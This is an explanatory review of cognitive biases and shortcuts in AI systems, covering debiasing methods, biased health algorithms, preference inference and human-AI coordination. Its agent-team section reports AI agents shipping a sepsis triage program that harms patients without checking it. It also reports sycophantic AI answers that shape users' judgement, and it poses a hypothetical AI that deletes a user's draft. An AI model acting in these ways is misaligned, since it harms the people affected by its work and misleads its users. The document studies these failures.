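| Look for biases in general | 68.3% | 41.0% | 73.8% | 30.2% |
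| Look for the named bias | 79.0% | 60.0% | 93.5% | 56.1% |

When the bias was named, the option to abstain reduced wrong answers from 43 to 8, but also right answers from 162 to 115. Abstaining was worthwhile only if a wrong answer did more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer did good, which is plausible in medicine but probably not true for a quiz app. The general warning made GPT-4 so hesitant that it gave fewer right answers than it did with no warning.

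Small changes in the prompt could also affect answers more than the debiasing did. On the 30 questions about sample size, GPT-4 got 6 right when it had to answer and 28 right when it was allowed to abstain, although it abstained only once. The option to abstain somehow changed its answers to the other questions. Differences of a few points between prompts are therefore weak evidence that one prompt is better than another.

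Naming the bias is also a strong hint that users could seldom give in ordinary conversation. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the bias in each question, and it named the exact one 65% of the time and a closely related one another 15% of the time. But every question contained a bias, and a program that looks for biases in ordinary questions will sometimes find one where none exists.

### Rewriting the prompt

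Another approach is to remove the misleading part of the prompt before the model answers. *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called self-adaptive cognitive debiasing. The model checks each sentence of the prompt for bias, names the type of bias, and rewrites the prompt to remove it. It repeats these steps until it finds nothing more to change.

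The researchers added misleading sentences to two-choice questions about finance, health care and law. The table shows GPT-4o's average accuracy across prompts with one such sentence and prompts with several.

| Method | Finance | Health care | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 61.5% | 32.3% | 50.0% |
| Warning about bias | 72.0% | 43.3% | 64.3% |
| Rewriting the prompt once | 92.5% | 86.8% | 90.8% |
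| Self-adaptive debiasing | 95.0% | 89.8% | 94.0% |

Rewriting works better than a warning. A single rewrite produced most of the gain for GPT-4o, while weaker models benefited more from the repeated checks. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the finance questions was 62.0% with one rewrite and 85.3% with the full method.

But every added sentence pointed to the wrong answer. Because there were only two options, a program that always chose the opposite of what the sentence suggested would have scored 100% without reading the question. The test therefore rewards a model for distrusting the added information and includes no cases where that information is useful.

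Some of the added sentences would be useful if they were true. One states that option B is the answer to 70% of the questions. The researchers classify this as a trigger for availability bias, but it is a base rate, and ignoring base rates is one of the errors that Kahneman and Tversky documented. Suppose that a model with no initial reason to favour either option assigns A a 60% probability after reading the question. If B really is right 70% of the time, the odds of A are (0.6/0.4) × (0.3/0.7), or about 0.64. A then has only a 39% chance of being right, so the model should choose B.

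The sentence used to trigger loss aversion raises the same problem. It threatens severe punishment for wrongly choosing A and none for wrongly choosing B. If a model accepts this as true, choosing B is reasonable unless A is very likely to be correct. In these cases, Lyu and colleagues measured resistance to false information more than resistance to bias. This resistance helps against a manipulative user, but it could also make a model ignore a true warning.

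### Can debiasing go too far?

A debiasing method goes too far if it stops a model from using a shortcut that would have given the right answer. To detect this, researchers have to include questions where the cue points to the right answer. Questions with no cue are a weaker check, but they can still reveal side effects.

When Huang and colleagues added debiasing instructions to their prompts, the models' choices depended much less on the order of the options, but accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points on judgement questions, which covered anchoring, sunk costs and similar biases. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the model's answer without the biasing cue, so the instructions had moved the models further from their own unbiased answers. The models may have overcorrected, or the extra text may have disturbed their answers in some other way.

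They also tried to remove biases from inside the model. While a model works, its internal state is a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers averaged the difference between the states produced by prompts that encouraged a shortcut and prompts that discouraged it. This gave a direction, *v*, and they subtracted a multiple of it:

new *h* = *h* − *αv*

The method reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. It had little effect on Llama's other abilities, but correcting judgement biases lowered Qwen's scores on other tests by 19 points. Random directions reduced bias almost as much as the learned ones, which did only 1.6% better. Much of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from removing a particular bias.

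One of the prompts that discouraged shortcuts told the model that similar past cases do not reliably predict future performance. This is wrong as general advice, and a model that fully followed it would lose good heuristics, such as the recency rule for flu, along with the bias.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports a similar intervention and its effect on the same questions without the misleading cue. Accuracy on these stayed between 94% and 98%, compared with 99% after a random change of the same size. The intervention corrected about 15% to 20% of the errors caused by anchors and suggested answers. If it corrected 17 out of 100 misled answers and spoiled 4 out of 100 correct ones, it would improve overall accuracy only when the model would otherwise be misled on more than 19% of questions. A developer needs results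 on questions both with and without the cue to calculate this threshold.

Forecasting is a better test because the value of the shortcut can vary. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) studies how strongly a model's forecasts react to the latest value in series with different degrees of persistence. At a persistence of 0, the latest value is no guide to the next one, while at 1 it carries over in full, so repeating it is a sensible forecast. The study's measure is negative when a model overreacts. A warning against extrapolating recent trends changed the measure from −0.456 to −0.438 at a persistence of 0, and from −0.260 to −0.150 at a persistence of 1. The measure remained clearly negative at every level of persistence, so the warning corrected too little, and it helped least where the latest value was least useful. After fine-tuning, the overreaction was no longer statistically significant.

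For anchoring, the equivalent test is to change where the number comes from. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* presents the same numbers either as the output of a random generator or as figures from a reliable source. A model should ignore the random number but use the reliable one. Suppose a model's own estimate of a house price and a surveyor's estimate are independent, and each has a typical error of $20,000. Averaging them reduces the typical error to about $14,000. A model trained to disregard every number in the prompt would do well on the random version but lose that improvement when the source is reliable.

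## What harm do biases and shortcuts cause in deployed systems?

A laboratory test can show that a model gives biased answers, but not how many people those answers affect or whether anyone corrects them. To find that out, researchers need a system's predictions, the decisions people made with them, and the outcomes. Companies rarely share all three. A program that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care is an exception.

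### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many US hospitals offer patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

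No database records "need", so the developer trained the program to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year. Sicker patients usually cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, and that mistrust and unequal treatment also reduce the care Black patients receive.

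Suppose that hospitals spend $2,500 per chronic condition on patients in one group and $2,000 on patients in another. A predicted cost of $10,000 then means four conditions in the first group and five in the second. The real gap was also about one condition. The program automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk, and at that score Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

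The developer had left race out of the program's inputs, which did not prevent the bias. A standard statistical check would have missed it too. The check asks whether patients with the same score *R* have the same average outcome *Y* in both groups:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

The program roughly passes if *Y* is cost, since at the median score care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. It clearly fails if *Y* is the number of chronic illnesses. The check therefore detects this kind of bias only if the tester chooses a better outcome measure than the developer did.

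To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which can't be known in advance. The researchers also trained their own programs, which gives a more realistic comparison. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the program was trained to predict costs, and 26.7% when it was trained to predict active chronic conditions. The second group accounted for more of all active chronic conditions (14.8% instead of 10.5%) but less of all costs (12.1% instead of 16.5%).

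UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum developed the tool, replied that the score was only one of many elements in the decision and that the doctor's expertise was the most important, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. In the hospital's data, doctors corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

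### What changed after the study

The developer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then kept the model's inputs and training process but had it predict a mixture of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

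In October 2019, New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling the company to show that an algorithm it used was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it (FOX 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*).

A 2024 federal rule requires the hospitals and insurers it covers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). This duty would apply to the Optum tool, which used age and sex. But the tool's bias came from predicting cost, so a cost predictor without such inputs could have the same bias and not be covered by the duty. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply.

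The rule holds the organisation that uses a tool responsible. The law firm McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains that the US health department declined requests to make developers share the liability. A hospital may be unable to see how a commercial tool was trained, so the duty falls on the party with less information. Before the May 2025 compliance deadline, the American College of Radiology reported that a reorganisation of the department and the removal of online guidance had made the department's enforcement plans less clear.

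California's Department of Health Care Services has designed a tool that addresses the cause more directly. According to its *RSST Transparency Document* (2025), the tool also looks for people who are likely to go without recommended care despite known health risks. A model that predicts only costs would tend to give these people low scores. As of July 2025, the state had not decided whether to formally adopt the tool.

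The same problem can arise wherever training data record what institutions did instead of what people needed or deserved. Obermeyer and colleagues mention hiring programs that predict supervisors' ratings and policing programs that predict recorded crime, which depends partly on where the police look. A simpler model would not solve this, because even a three-question decision tree that predicted cost would underestimate the needs of patients who receive less care.

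### A classifier that recognised the hospital

Developers chose the cost measure deliberately, but a neural network can also find a misleading shortcut that nobody chose. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested the networks on new images from both places and from a third source in Indiana. The screening was simulated and did not affect any patient's care.

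The researchers measured performance by the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows the results for a network trained on images from both hospitals.

| Test images | Score |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
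| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The first score is misleading because a network could rank patients well in the mixed set just by recognising the hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH images. A rule that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, scored 0.861.

A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left or right, but covering it up would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the source.

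To test whether networks exploit such differences, the researchers created training sets with the same total number of pneumonia cases but varied how many came from each of the two hospitals. When the cases were split equally, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 99% of the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. Making the shortcut more useful thus raised the score at the two hospitals and probably lowered it elsewhere, though the Indiana scores are uncertain because they are based on only 39 pneumonia cases.

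### Is the shortcut rational in its own hospital?

Fabi and Hagendorff defend shortcuts like this one as ecologically rational, comparing them to the single cue that guides an outfielder to a ball. In their view, the network does very well on images from its own hospital, and if it fails elsewhere, the experimenters are at fault for training it on data with too little variety. They exaggerate when they write that the network "failed completely" at a new hospital, since it scored 0.815 in Indiana.

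The main problem with this defence is that the shortcut does not help within a single hospital. All NIH images carry signs of coming from the NIH, so those signs cannot distinguish a sick NIH patient from a healthy one. This explains why the network's score fell to 0.805 and 0.733 when the hospitals were tested separately. The shortcut works only when images from both hospitals are mixed, so it is no use to a doctor at Mount Sinai, who already knows where the patient is.

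Pneumonia rates can also differ between departments of the same hospital. Among portable X-rays at Mount Sinai, 41% from inpatient wards and 33% from the emergency department showed signs of pneumonia, and a network could tell the two departments apart perfectly. But there were few emergency images, and ranking patients by department alone would score only about 0.51.

Even a helpful shortcut may stop working when its environment changes. In a study by Zech and colleagues, two hospital departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images by hand. A hospital that buys new scanners has no obvious reason to retest its pneumonia software.

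Failures can also be hard to notice. A doctor may never find out that a patient the software cleared had pneumonia, and usually doesn't know which cues the software used. By contrast, an outfielder sees where the ball lands, and a forecaster who repeats last week's flu figure gets the correct figure a week later. Both also know which cue their rule relies on.

Even a cue that is reliable in every hospital can fail the patients who most need a diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A network that learned to find tubes could score well at many hospitals for years but might miss untreated patients in an emergency department. Evaluators therefore have to measure a shortcut's accuracy on the patients whose treatment depends on the diagnosis.

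In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) reject Fabi and Hagendorff's proposal for a different reason. They warn that ignoring base rates in medicine can lead to wrong diagnoses and unnecessary treatment. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 80% of cases but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, 107 will test positive, and only 8 of them will be ill. Their warning is a good argument against building in base-rate neglect, but it doesn't apply to the X-ray network, which relied too much on each hospital's base rate.

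Testing at other hospitals is the obvious safeguard against shortcuts. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* reports that several standard networks did well on a public dataset from one Chinese hospital but worse at another. The largest drop was 0.19 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. The second hospital also used a stricter procedure to diagnose pneumonia, so shortcuts may explain only part of the drop.

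### People who learn a program's bias

People who use a biased program may become more biased themselves. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in three stages in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

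The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. Suppose that the answers are completely random except that 53% of them are "more sad". If a program gives that answer with probability *q*, it matches the training answers with probability

0.53*q* + 0.47(1 − *q*) = 0.47 + 0.06*q*

The program matches the most answers by always answering "more sad". A network the researchers trained on such answers did that. When they instead trained it on correct answers and changed 3% of them to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3%. Cleaner data can therefore reduce the amplification even if the average bias stays the same.

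In the third stage, a new group of 50 people judged faces alone and then with the biased network. With the network, they gave their own answer first, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. When the two answers differed, they changed theirs 33% of the time. Their first answers also shifted. The share that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% when they worked alone to 56.3% with the network, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations, and reached 61.4% in the last block of trials. Many participants had started with a slight bias and lost it with practice while working alone, but it returned when they worked with the network.

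People who worked with human partners showed no significant shift. One reason is that the human partners were less biased than the network, answering "more sad" 55% of the time. Beliefs about the partner also mattered. By the last block, the share of participants' "more sad" answers rose to 55.3% when the researchers presented the network as a person, and to 54.6% when they presented human answers as coming from an AI.

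In a second experiment, participants estimated the share of moving dots that were going right, using a program that overestimated it by about 25 percentage points. Over 30 trials with the program, they overestimated by 2.7 points on average, compared with 0.6 points in the trials they had done alone beforehand. An accurate program reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The biased and accurate programs influenced participants equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

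Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed White men. After seeing such pictures, participants were more likely to pick a White man from six faces as the probable financial manager.

These experiments show that people can absorb a program's bias quickly. They provide less evidence for the "snowball effect" that Glickman and Sharot describe, because that would require training a new program on the more biased answers and repeating the process. People outside the laboratory may also get feedback that corrects them.

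A program can also reinforce a user's bias by agreeing with it. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering AI answers can make people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and repair the relationship. People also trusted the flattering AI more.

### Teams of agents in which nobody checks

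People in groups often fail to act on a problem because each assumes somebody else will. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in teams of AI agents.

In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for at most 14. Even a perfect program could catch only half the cases on that budget, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

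A single agent usually gave more weight to safety than a team did. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers that could not talk to one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 1 point with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 points with Opus 4.1, both less capable models. In a second task, agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its results on one other task.

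The researchers tried several ways to make the teams safer. The table shows how many percentage points each one added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged across the models. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
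| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, who was responsible for the whole system and could change anyone's code. Having a safety lead was very effective in the sepsis task but made no clear difference in the news task unless the team also had a written specification. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work.

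Diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis results much better than the news results. Srinivasan and colleagues recorded whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. After they adjusted for these three steps, the single agent's advantage fell from 24.1 points to 3.9 in the sepsis task, but only from 12.4 to 10.4 in the news task. The researchers did not assign the steps at random, so even the sepsis result does not prove that the steps caused the difference. They also used a language model to label the agents' records. The model had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations.

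It is also unclear whether the agents inherited this failing from people. Developers train agents to stay within their assigned tasks, which is often safer than letting them change other agents' work. An agent told to write one part of a program may leave the rest alone because of that training. Making one agent responsible for the whole system is a sensible remedy under either explanation. All the models came from Anthropic, and the researchers designed the goals to conflict, so the size of the gap in ordinary work is unknown.

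Other familiar biases can waste resources when agents negotiate. In *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks*, Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that divide capacity in a mobile network. A fixed opening proposal acted as an anchor, and randomising it doubled the energy savings, to a peak of 25%. In another test, agents with a memory designed to avoid recency and confirmation bias saved about 40% more energy than agents with no memory. That comparison does not separate the benefit of removing the biases from the benefit of having a memory at all.

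### The same error in every case

Doctors, managers and judges also make biased decisions, but they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose that ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, all ten will reject about one suitable applicant in ten million. If they all use the same program, and it always gives an applicant the same result, all ten will reject the same 20% of suitable applicants, even though each employer's error rate is unchanged.

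Shared errors also make the total harm less predictable. If each of *n* decisions is wrong with probability *p*, and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then

variance of the overall error rate = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Across 1,000 decisions, each with a 10% chance of error, the standard deviation of the error rate is about 1 percentage point if the errors are independent. If the correlation between errors is only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 9.5 points, so an error rate of 25% or 30% is no longer extraordinary.

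Switching suppliers does not always remove a bias. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used health-risk tools, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, by how accurately they predicted cost. A hospital that switched to the most accurate of them could easily have kept the same bias. Similarly, the agents that reviewed one another's work in the sepsis task were all copies of one model and may have missed the same errors, although the study did not test this.

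Researchers can examine a program more thoroughly than they can examine a person. Obermeyer and colleagues compared a program's scores with the health of nearly 50,000 patients, found the source of the bias and measured how much a different training target would reduce it. Nobody can rerun a doctor's past decisions with one assumption changed. But this kind of audit requires access to the program's data, which companies often keep secret. Neural networks are also harder to interpret than short written rules. The X-ray network had about 7 million parameters, and Zech and colleagues say the available methods for identifying which image features it used are inexact.

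Programs can also make better decisions than the people they would replace. The best-known evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City, where judges decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to return to court. In simulations, it could reduce such failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing failures. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

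The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore made use of differences in leniency between judges who handle similar cases. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until it had jailed as many people as a stricter judge would. This method relies mostly on defendants whose behaviour is known, but it still assumes that judges care only about the outcome the algorithm predicts. A judge may also consider other things, such as how jail would affect a defendant's family.

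The hospital data show a similar pattern. The patients who joined the care programme had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, while an equally large group chosen by the researchers' health predictor would have had 7.6%. However, doctors also had to consider eligibility rules and other facts missing from the data. Both studies compare people's decisions with those an algorithm would have made alone. In practice, a judge or doctor usually sees the algorithm's advice and makes the final decision, so the results also depend on when that person follows it.

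## Should an AI that works with people model their biases, or share them?

A doctor who sees a program's first guess may stay too close to it. A program can allow for this by, for example, hiding its guess until the doctor has written down a diagnosis. Such a program models the doctor's anchoring bias, but it would share the bias only if its own estimates moved towards whatever number came first. Gulati and colleagues want research on both modelling and sharing biases. They ask, for instance, whether people would trust a system more if it recommended few changes, as a person attached to the status quo might, but they leave that question open. Most of the evidence so far concerns systems that model people's biases to learn what people want, act alongside them or advise them.

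### Working out what people want

Many programs infer preferences from past choices, as social networks do when they select posts. One common technique, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for the goals that would make a person's behaviour sensible. It usually allows for random slips by assuming that people pick better options more often, as in the softmax rule, but systematic mistakes are harder to handle.

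Suppose a student has an essay due on Wednesday. Writing it takes 6 units of effort on Monday, 8 on Tuesday and 13 in a rush on Wednesday. The student shows hyperbolic discounting, which here means dividing effort that is *d* days away by 1 + *d*. The table shows how large each effort feels.

| Day of decision | Write on Monday | Write on Tuesday | Write on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 6 | 4 | 4.3 |
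| Tuesday | – | 8 | 6.5 |
| Wednesday | – | – | 13 |

On Monday the student plans to write on Tuesday, but on Tuesday waiting looks better again. When the student chooses a cost of 13 over a cost of 6, a program that assumes rational choice infers that late work has a hidden benefit worth at least 7. It might then schedule all the student's work for the last day. A program that models the discounting could instead offer the student, on Monday, a binding appointment to write on Tuesday. The student would accept and save 5 units.

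Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that allows for people's biases when it infers what they want. In one example, someone chooses a doughnut shop on two trips and a vegetarian café on a third. A standard model infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as a random slip. Their model, which allows for temptation, gave only a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, though the figure rises if the model assumes less randomness in people's choices. In a separate test with 120 people, two groups saw evidence from two trips that the walker liked the café. One group then explained a trip that ended at the doughnut shop, and its top-rated explanation was that the walker gave in to temptation. The other group explained a detour around the shop, and rated avoiding temptation highest.

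*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) finds that when people's choices come from two competing mental systems, a program that assumes they are rational can recommend changes that leave them worse off.

#### Delay does not prove procrastination

The essay example was easy because we knew how much effort the task took. In real life, people may put off a task because they expect an easier day for it. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) compares two people who have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has no bias, while the other gives everything in the future only 80% of its proper weight. The trouble of paying also varies from day to day in a different way for each of them. Their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than half a percentage point.

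Heidhues and Strack prove that the problem in this example is general. Suppose an observer sees only when people finish a task, and those people become no less likely to finish as the deadline approaches. Then for any strength of bias, including none, some distribution of daily costs explains the pattern. The proof covers people who fully foresee their own bias and people who don't foresee it at all.

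Programs can also find a bias that isn't there. In another example, the person is unbiased, and an analyst knows the average and spread of the daily payoffs but assumes the wrong shape for their distribution. Depending on the shape, the analyst estimates that the person gives the future between 56% and 82% of its proper weight. Knowing how much the person would pay each day to be rid of the task would help, but in this example five days of answers were too few. Twenty were enough if the analyst also knew the person's long-run patience.

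#### Why more data cannot settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the difficulty is more general. It splits behaviour into a reward function *R*, which describes what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions. Take someone who orders fish every Friday. They may like fish and choose well, hate fish and reliably choose the worst dish, or have no preference and order fish out of habit. All three accounts predict every order, so watching more Fridays won't show which one is right.

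Scientists often choose between such accounts by preferring the simplest. But if −*p* is a planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

The account in which the person always acts against their own wishes needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the sensible one. The account with no preferences is probably simpler than both, because it doesn't have to describe human biases. This argument about simplicity is only semi-formal, since the length of a description depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions", which no observation can supply. Some of these need not be controversial, such as the assumption that diners don't usually want a bad meal.

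Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a program can learn people's biases from weak assumptions. One version started with data on simulated people pursuing known goals, and another assumed that the people were close to optimal. A neural network then learned how they planned, whatever their biases. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so imprecisely that the errors outweighed the gain. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about biases.

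People who are still learning a task pose another problem. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), if an observer knows only that someone's choices will become good in the long run, it can learn which action that person prefers in each situation, but nothing general about how they rank the other actions. A household robot might learn that its owner wants tea, but not what to bring when the tea runs out.

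#### When a bias reveals more than good sense

Irrational behaviour can also reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers with four possible sets of preferences, which placed different weights on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their preferences. Those who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise.

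Chan and colleagues measured how much a program learned about a driver's preferences when it knew how far ahead the driver planned. It learned 0.696 units of information from short-sighted drivers and 0.004 from far-sighted ones. For comparison, ruling out two of four equally likely possibilities provides about 0.69 units, and identifying the correct one provides ln 4, or about 1.39. Nobody would want a self-driving car to leave the road to overtake, so here a program benefits from modelling a bias that would be dangerous to share.

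In small random environments, every bias tested except one modelled on prospect theory revealed more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour did, given enough observations. But this comparison used the most revealing strength of each bias, and the program inferring the preferences knew that strength exactly. When the program instead treated a biased person as rational apart from random slips, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial assumptions. Assuming the right type of bias often worked better than this standard model, even if the assumed strength was wrong. All the people in these tests were simulated, because researchers cannot check a real person's inferred preferences against the true ones.

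An AI that assumes the wrong type of bias can badly misread what a person wants. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects to need two weeks and misses the deadline. The student misjudged how long writing takes. A program that assumes hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

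#### Discounting doubtful feedback

Two methods proposed in 2026 are designed to estimate how much a program should trust each piece of human feedback. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a robot estimates how much attention a person paid to each feature of a task. For example, someone showing the robot how to carry a cup past a laptop may watch the distance between them and forget about the cup's height. If the height varies, the robot can't tell whether height is unimportant or the person overlooked it. The robot therefore states in words what it has inferred so the person can correct it.

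Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply a similar idea to language models that learn from people's ratings. Another language model estimates the probability *D* that a rating reflects a cognitive bias. The rating then gets the weight

*β* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*θ* − *D*)))

where *θ* is the threshold at which the weight falls to one half, and *k* sets how sharply it falls. With *k* = 10 and *θ* = 0.5, a rating with a 20% chance of bias gets a weight of 0.95 and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02.

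In their main tests, three out of four ratings favoured the biased answer. The correct answer can win only if each rating that supports it gets more than three times the weight of each of the others. The weights above easily meet this condition. But if the judge estimates the chance of bias at 45% for good ratings and 55% for bad ones, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38, and the model still learns the bias.

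Horter and colleagues report that their method made models less likely to prefer biased answers without harming their other abilities. However, they simulated the biased ratings and used questions for which researchers had already identified the better answer. For some types of bias, one judge's verdicts were also backwards, so they had to reverse them. When people rate a poem or personal advice, there is usually no agreed answer, and the method could replace what people want with another language model's judgment of what is reasonable. This is one of the normative assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann meant.

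### Acting alongside people

A program that works with people has to predict their actions, including their mistakes. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simple version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks share a kitchen to make and serve onion soup. Agents that had practised only with copies of themselves scored very well together but much worse with people. For example, if all the copies walk clockwise around the kitchen, an agent never learns what to do when somebody comes the other way.

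The researchers then trained a network to imitate recorded human players and used it as the partner for training a new agent. The new agent learned to play well with a humanlike partner rather than to play like a human itself. In a study with 60 people, it scored higher overall than the agents trained without human data, although the advantage was less clear than in simulation.

An AI may not need human data to learn to work with people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained an agent with many self-taught partners, including versions saved early in training, when they still played badly. When paired with real people, the agent outscored one trained with an imitation of human play, and people preferred it. Practice with varied and fallible partners therefore seems to matter more than copying specifically human faults.

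Chess researchers use a program that shares people's mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), by McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, introduced Maia, a set of networks trained on online games by players of different strengths. Maia predicts a player's exact move about half the time, considerably more often than engines built to win. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues paired Maia with stronger engines and let chance decide which partner made each move. Engines adapted to Maia won more team games than a conventional engine that was stronger on its own. A position that only a grandmaster can handle is of little use when a weaker partner may have to move next. Maia's errors were useful because it stood in for a person, but its partner only had to anticipate them. These tests did not show how well the adapted engines work with human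 partners.

#### An assistant that learns a user's habits

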